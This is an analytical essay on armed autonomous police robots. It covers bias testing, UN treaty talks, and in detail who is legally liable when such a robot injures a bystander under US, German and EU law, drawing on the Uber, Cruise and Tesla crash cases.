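One program is much easier to test than a thousand officers. Researchers could show it the same scene twice, changing only the suspect's skin colour, and compare its responses. If they found a bias, an update might reduce it in every robot at once, whereas retraining officers takes years and may not work. A shared program could therefore be fairer than police are now, if outsiders can test it and the department has to act on the results. Chengeta (2016), in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement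 rules*, expects governments to be as secretive about autonomous weapons as they have been about armed drones. If he is right, police would lose much of the benefit of testing and still risk repeating the same error in every robot.

Even a fair program would not ensure fair policing. Asaro points out that police would probably send robots where past records show the most crime. More patrols there would produce more encounters and arrests, which would seem to justify still more patrols. A poor neighbourhood could end up with far more robots than a rich one, even if every robot treated everyone equally. Checking the software would not reveal this disparity, but it might become visible if police followed the Policing Project's rule and announced where patrol robots will go.

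### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, mainly as weapons of war. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty about arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Human Rights Watch (2025) says the talks have focused narrowly on the law of war. The group prefers the UN General Assembly, which held a meeting on the subject in May 2025, because countries outside the CCW can take part there and human rights get more attention.

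The subject's official name, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", leaves out much of policing. A Taser drone might escape discussion because its maker does not describe it as lethal. Privacy International (2026) highlights the view that the word "lethal" limits scrutiny of these weapons. Heyns (2017) had already suggested dropping the word, since police might fit less-lethal weapons to the same machines.

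Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would apply in peacetime as well as war. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. By April 2025, at least 129 countries supported negotiating a binding agreement, but they may not all agree that it should cover the police.

The CCW's group of experts was still meeting in September 2026, when Human Rights Watch (2026) addressed it, and was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in November. The group had to agree by consensus on elements of a possible agreement, so a few countries could block a strong text. Countries would also have to negotiate and ratify any treaty before it bound them, and a treaty that covered only armed conflict would not apply to ordinary policing.

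Existing rules on force apply to autonomous robots, because police need a lawful reason to use force whatever weapon they choose. A new treaty could add a clear ban that did not depend on proving after a death that the machine had misjudged the person.

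## Who answers when an autonomous police robot does harm

The less a person decides, the harder it is to blame anyone when a police robot hurts somebody. Compensating the victim does not have to be harder, because a court can make a department or manufacturer pay without finding that any individual did wrong. But people injured by police face several obstacles in American law, and one of them could get worse if no officer is at the controls.

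### One injury, three arrangements

Suppose police send a ground robot fitted with a Taser to deal with a man carrying a hammer in a car park behind some shops. The man has already left. A shop worker comes out of a back door with a broom, the robot fires at her, and she falls and fractures her skull.

In the remote-control case, an officer at the station mistook her for the man and pressed the button. In the case with a human on the loop, software classified her as the suspect, and a supervisor had seven seconds to veto the shot but missed the alert. In the case with a human out of the loop, the software fired and nobody could have intervened. The table shows roughly how American law would treat everyone involved.

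| | Remote control | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Could face discipline, a lawsuit and, if she was reckless, prosecution | Could face discipline for missing the alert, but a lawsuit or prosecution would be harder | There is none |
| Commander | Answers for bad orders or supervision | Also answers for giving one person too many robots | Is the main individual target, for sending the robot |
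| Department | Liable if its policy or training caused the mistake | The same, including its rules on vetoes | The same, including the settings it chose |
| Manufacturer | Liable if a faulty camera or control misled the operator | Also liable if the veto design was defective | Liable if the robot was defective |
| Software supplier | Usually not involved | Possibly liable if a defect caused the wrong classification | The same |

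Discipline is the easiest of these because it requires only a broken department rule, but it does nothing for the worker's medical bills.

Remote control is the simplest case because, as Scherer argued about Dallas, the law treats the operator as if she had acted in person. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took the same view in A&E's *Robot Cops Are Coming Soon. How Much Power Will They Have?* (2018). He also considered a robot that wrongly recommends force and shows the operator where to press. She could argue that the design misled her, but Calo thought she would still be responsible for a truly wrongful shot.

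### Criminal intent

To convict an officer under the main federal civil rights statute, prosecutors must prove that she wilfully violated someone's rights. State assault charges usually require intent or recklessness. An operator who honestly mistook a broom for a hammer would probably not be convicted of either offence, but one who fired without looking at the video might be.

The supervisor on the loop would be even harder to prosecute because she did nothing. Prosecutors would have to show that she had a legal duty to stop the shot and that missing the alert was criminally careless. If the department had given her three other robots to watch, a jury might well decide that her mistake was not criminal.

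If no human supervises a police robot, its software cannot take the operator's place in court. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an AI system lacks legal personhood and intent, so there may be no one responsible for a crime. Calo gives the example of a hybrid car that learns to run its engine in the garage overnight so that it starts each day with a full battery, and kills the family with carbon monoxide. The manufacturer could plausibly say that it never foresaw this kind of harm, which would leave "victims without perpetrators".

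Prosecutors could still examine earlier decisions. A police chief who knew that the robot had fired at bystanders in tests and sent it out anyway might be reckless. But Sinclair points out that criminal law seldom gives victims relief even when a human officer used force, so the worker's best hope is a civil suit.

### The officer and the city

Section 1983, an 1871 federal law, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. The worker would first have to show which right the police violated. Under the *Brower* decision on roadblocks, police seize someone only if they stop her by means they intended to use. An operator who aimed at the worker, thinking she was the suspect, seized her. If the operator aimed at the man and hit the worker by accident, many courts would say there was no seizure. The worker would then have to show that the officer's conduct "shocks the conscience",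 which is much harder. Courts have not settled how to treat a shot that followed a wrong classification. It looks more like mistaken identity than an accidental hit, because police intended the robot to stop whoever the software selected.

Qualified immunity is the next obstacle. It protects an individual officer from paying damages unless she violated a "clearly established" right, which usually means an earlier court decision condemned similar conduct. There seems to be no decision about a supervisor who failed to veto a robot's shot, so the first victims would have the hardest time winning damages.

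Qualified immunity ends fewer cases than its reputation suggests. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, studied 1,183 civil rights suits against police in five federal court districts. She found in 2017 that where officers could have claimed qualified immunity, courts dismissed only 3.9 per cent of suits on that ground. That figure cannot include people who never sued because a lawyer told them they would lose, and suits over a new technology are probably more likely than average to be dismissed this way.

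A city has no qualified immunity, but it is not automatically liable for what its officers do. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a victim must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, so one operator's mistake is not enough. The worker could blame poor training, but she would normally have to show a pattern of similar violations. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Court threw out a $14 million award to a man who had spent 18 years in prison after New Orleans prosecutors hid evidence, because he had not shown such a pattern.

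Autonomy might make part of *Monell* easier to satisfy. If a police chief with final authority over the matter approves how certain the software must be before it fires, that setting applies to every encounter and looks much more like a policy than an officer's split-second decision does. But the worker would still have to prove that the policy was unconstitutional or that the city ignored an obvious risk. A city that had relied on good test results could deny both.

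The bigger problem is that victims usually get compensation from the city by suing the operator. Schwartz found in an earlier study of 44 large police forces that officers personally paid 0.02 per cent of what victims of civil rights violations received between 2006 and 2011. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. A victim who can overcome an officer's immunity therefore usually gets paid without proving anything about city policy. If there is no operator, she may have to sue a commander who was not involved in the shooting, or meet the *Monell* test.

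State law offers another route, since many states make cities liable for their employees' negligence, but the limits can be severe. Texas normally caps a city's liability at $250,000 per injured person, which the cost of a fractured skull can easily exceed, and it excludes intentional wrongs such as battery.

### The manufacturer

Calo thinks a death caused by a robot with no operator would probably become a product liability case. American law recognises defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. In many states, someone who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The worker's lawyers might argue that the robot should have needed a match from two sensors before firing, or should have ordered her to stop and waited.

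Even very good software makes some mistakes, so a wrong classification does not prove a defect. The worker's lawyers would need an expert to examine the program and its test results. The manufacturer could reply that it had warned the department about people carrying tools, or that police had changed the settings. If another company sold the software separately, the worker might also have to argue that the software is legally a product, a question on which American courts disagree. If a court decided it was not, she would have to prove that the supplier was negligent.

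### Germany and the new European rules

German law makes it easier to find someone to pay. When an officer culpably breaches an official duty, the state compensates the victim and can recover the money from the officer only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, also compensates people harmed by unlawful police measures whether or not the police were at fault. The shop worker would have to show that the shot was unlawful, but not whose mistake it was. That rule covers less than full damages, so fault can still affect how much she gets.

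Individual operators are more exposed to prosecution in Germany than in the United States, because negligently injuring someone is a crime in Germany. Companies are less exposed there, because German courts can fine them but cannot convict them of a crime.

The European Union has also revised its rules on defective products. The new directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a robot must prove that it was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she does not have to prove negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the defect seems likely.

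These presumptions would help the worker a great deal, but only against the companies. The directive does not cover a department that misused a robot that had no defect, and the old rules still apply to a robot that went on sale before the December date.

Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, review automation in European policing and argue for more attention to the responsibility of organisations, the rights of staff who have to use these systems, and the public's right to an effective remedy. The German approach to compensation fits their argument fairly well, because it protects a careless operator from paying damages without leaving the victim to bear the loss.

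### The responsibility gap

Compensation does not settle who, if anyone, deserves blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. He says people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. Normally the operator is responsible if a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not.

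Matthias illustrates the problem with a vehicle on Mars. If a technician on Earth steers it into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, we don't blame her, because she had too little control. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain since landing, and falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer could not have predicted what the vehicle would learn. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

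Both parts of this argument are weaker for police robots. Police can do without an autonomous Taser, and no department is known to use one. A manufacturer can also stop the software from learning on patrol and change it only through tested updates. Even then, nobody could predict every classification, but testers could estimate how often the robot would fire at the wrong person, and a police chief could decide whether to accept that risk.

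Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied the argument to war. He argues that a programmer who warned the army about a weapon's limits has not been negligent, and that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. That leaves the commander. Armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target, because officers accept that risk when they fire. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target, and that the more a weapon really does, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. Like Heyns, he thinks that someone must take responsibility for each death.

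Several philosophers reject this conclusion. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander keeps control because he could have chosen not to activate the weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, divides responsibility among decision-makers at different levels of the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

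These replies show that someone made a choice, but not that the choice was wrong. Suppose the chief knew that the robot would wrongly fire once in 10,000 calls and had solid evidence that officers did so twice as often. She is responsible for sending the robot and should have to explain why she did, but it would be unfair to treat her as though she had shot the shop worker herself. A legislature can require her department to pay whenever the robot does harm, but that would not make her blameworthy.

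*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes having nobody to blame from having nobody who can explain the decision, and both from failing to give the public an explanation. For example, the shop worker could receive a large payout and never find out why the robot fired. The paper also describes a gap before any harm occurs, when nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it.

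### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will blame someone who had little control over what happened. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Operators had shut off pumps they should have left running. But the control room did not directly display the cooling water's level, so they had to infer it from a misleading reading elsewhere. Managers had also put up with a faulty filter system for weeks.

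The supervisor who missed the seven-second alert could easily end up in the same position. The department could say that a trained officer had the power to stop the robot, and the manufacturer could say that its veto button worked. Both statements would be true, even if the department had assigned her more scenes than anyone could monitor.

Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the machine. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her comparison suggests that police should not name an operator as being at fault in the first days after an injury, before anyone has examined the records.

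### Blame after three crashes

Cars provide better evidence than police robots because they have already injured people at different levels of automation. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on the loop killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Elish cites preliminary federal findings that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking.

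In its final report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The board named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against drivers losing attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

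This supports Elish on criminal blame, since only the person nearest the crash was convicted. But Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, because a driver who had been watching the road could probably have braked. There was also little responsibility gap, since the NTSB identified several people's decisions that had made the crash more likely, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

In October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco whom a human driver had just knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Because it had no driver to blame, attention went to the company, which reportedly paid her at least $8 million. Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine, but for giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, not for injuring her.

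In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash between Tesla, whose Autopilot was sharing the driving, and the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. It found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

The Uber, Cruise and Tesla cases suggest that victims can get money from companies even when it is hard to blame an individual. However, those companies had no protection like *Monell*. The shop worker could expect similar compensation from a robot's manufacturer, but not necessarily from a police department.

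### The records an investigator would need

To find out why the robot fired at the worker, an investigator would have to reconstruct what the software detected and what each person could have known.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Reason for the launch | Whether police should have sent an armed robot at all |
| Software version and settings | Whether the tested program was the one in use, and who chose the firing threshold |
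| Sensor logs | Whether the camera saw the broom clearly and how the software classified it |
| Recording of the operator's screen | Whether the alert appeared, and what else she was watching |
| Record of commands and overrides | Whether she tried to stop the shot, and how often she had vetoed others |

What the operator's screen showed is the easiest of these to overlook. A clear video from the robot might make her mistake look inexcusable, when her screen had shown a small, frozen picture behind another alert. The software version could also be lost if an automatic update replaced it the next morning before anyone had made a copy.

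EFF fears that police and the manufacturer would block an investigation by blaming each other, and that trade secrecy would also hinder it. The worry about secrecy has some precedent. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to a judge's use of a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its workings secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed such scores, with warnings about their limits. But in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered a company to let a defendant's experts examine its DNA analysis software under a confidentiality order. A court can therefore order disclosure despite trade secrecy, but a victim needs money to fight for it, and the public may still learn nothing.

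Missing data may be harder to overcome. In the Miami case, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Without such an expert, the victims might have lost. American federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. A police department that carelessly deleted a robot's logs after 30 days could avoid that penalty.

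### Remedies

Strict departmental liability, which Sinclair proposes, would help the worker most, because she would not have to meet the *Monell* test. The department could then bring the manufacturer into the case. Sinclair hopes the rule would make departments test and supervise their robots properly and discourage small departments from buying them. If a department's robots attended 10,000 calls a year and wrongly caused one serious injury that cost $2 million, this would add $200 to the cost of each call, which may be more than the robot saves.

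His rule covers only autonomous force that causes death or serious injury, so a worker with a sprained wrist would still fall under the ordinary rules. It would also give departments a reason to keep a nominal supervisor and claim that the robot was not autonomous. Applying the rule to all force by robot would avoid both problems. New Mexico has had a similar law for civil rights generally since 2021. It lets people sue public bodies directly in state court for violating the state constitution, with no qualified immunity and damages of up to about $2 million, but a victim still has to prove a violation.

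Naming a responsible officer, as in the blank-check proposal, would ensure that someone had to explain each deployment. But the department might choose a junior officer with no power to refuse, setting up a moral crumple zone in advance. The role should go to someone with the authority to stop a deployment. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a related approach to cars by making a company answerable for how an authorised car drives itself. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027, so there are no results yet.

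Chula Vista publishes a public log of its drone flights. When the magazine WIRED analysed about 10,000 of them in 2024, it found that roughly one in ten had no stated purpose and matched no emergency call. The log did not prevent those flights, but it let outsiders discover the problem. It would be much less use to the shop worker, because an entry with the time, place and reason for a launch does not explain a classification.

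Independent auditors can investigate more thoroughly. In March 2019, the Los Angeles police inspector general, who reports to a civilian commission, found that officers had been inconsistent in using a data program to label people chronic offenders. The department ended the program the next month. The inspector general had access to the records and a commission willing to listen, which many places lack. The Policing Project proposes adding independent safety tests and requiring vendors to be able to disable robots that police use illegally. Disabling a robot could quickly prevent a second injury, though a company may be reluctant to do this to a customer.

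Approval by elected officials comes before any harm. California's AB 481 requires police to report every year on how they used their military-style equipment, what it cost and what complaints they received, and the governing body must decide whether to renew its approval. The law contributed to San Francisco's reversal on lethal robots, but nobody seems to have measured whether it reduces injuries or misuse across the state. It also provides no compensation. Its category for robots covers "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles, so a department could argue that the law doesn't cover an autonomous robot because nobody pilots it. A city council can close that loophole by adding autonomous robots to the list of covered equipment.

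Before approving an armed robot, a council with this power could also require the department to accept liability for any wrongful injury, preserve the robot's logs and exact software after every use of force, and buy only from manufacturers that agree to give investigators access. The shop worker would then have a defendant and the evidence she needed, without waiting for the Supreme Court to reconsider *Monell*.
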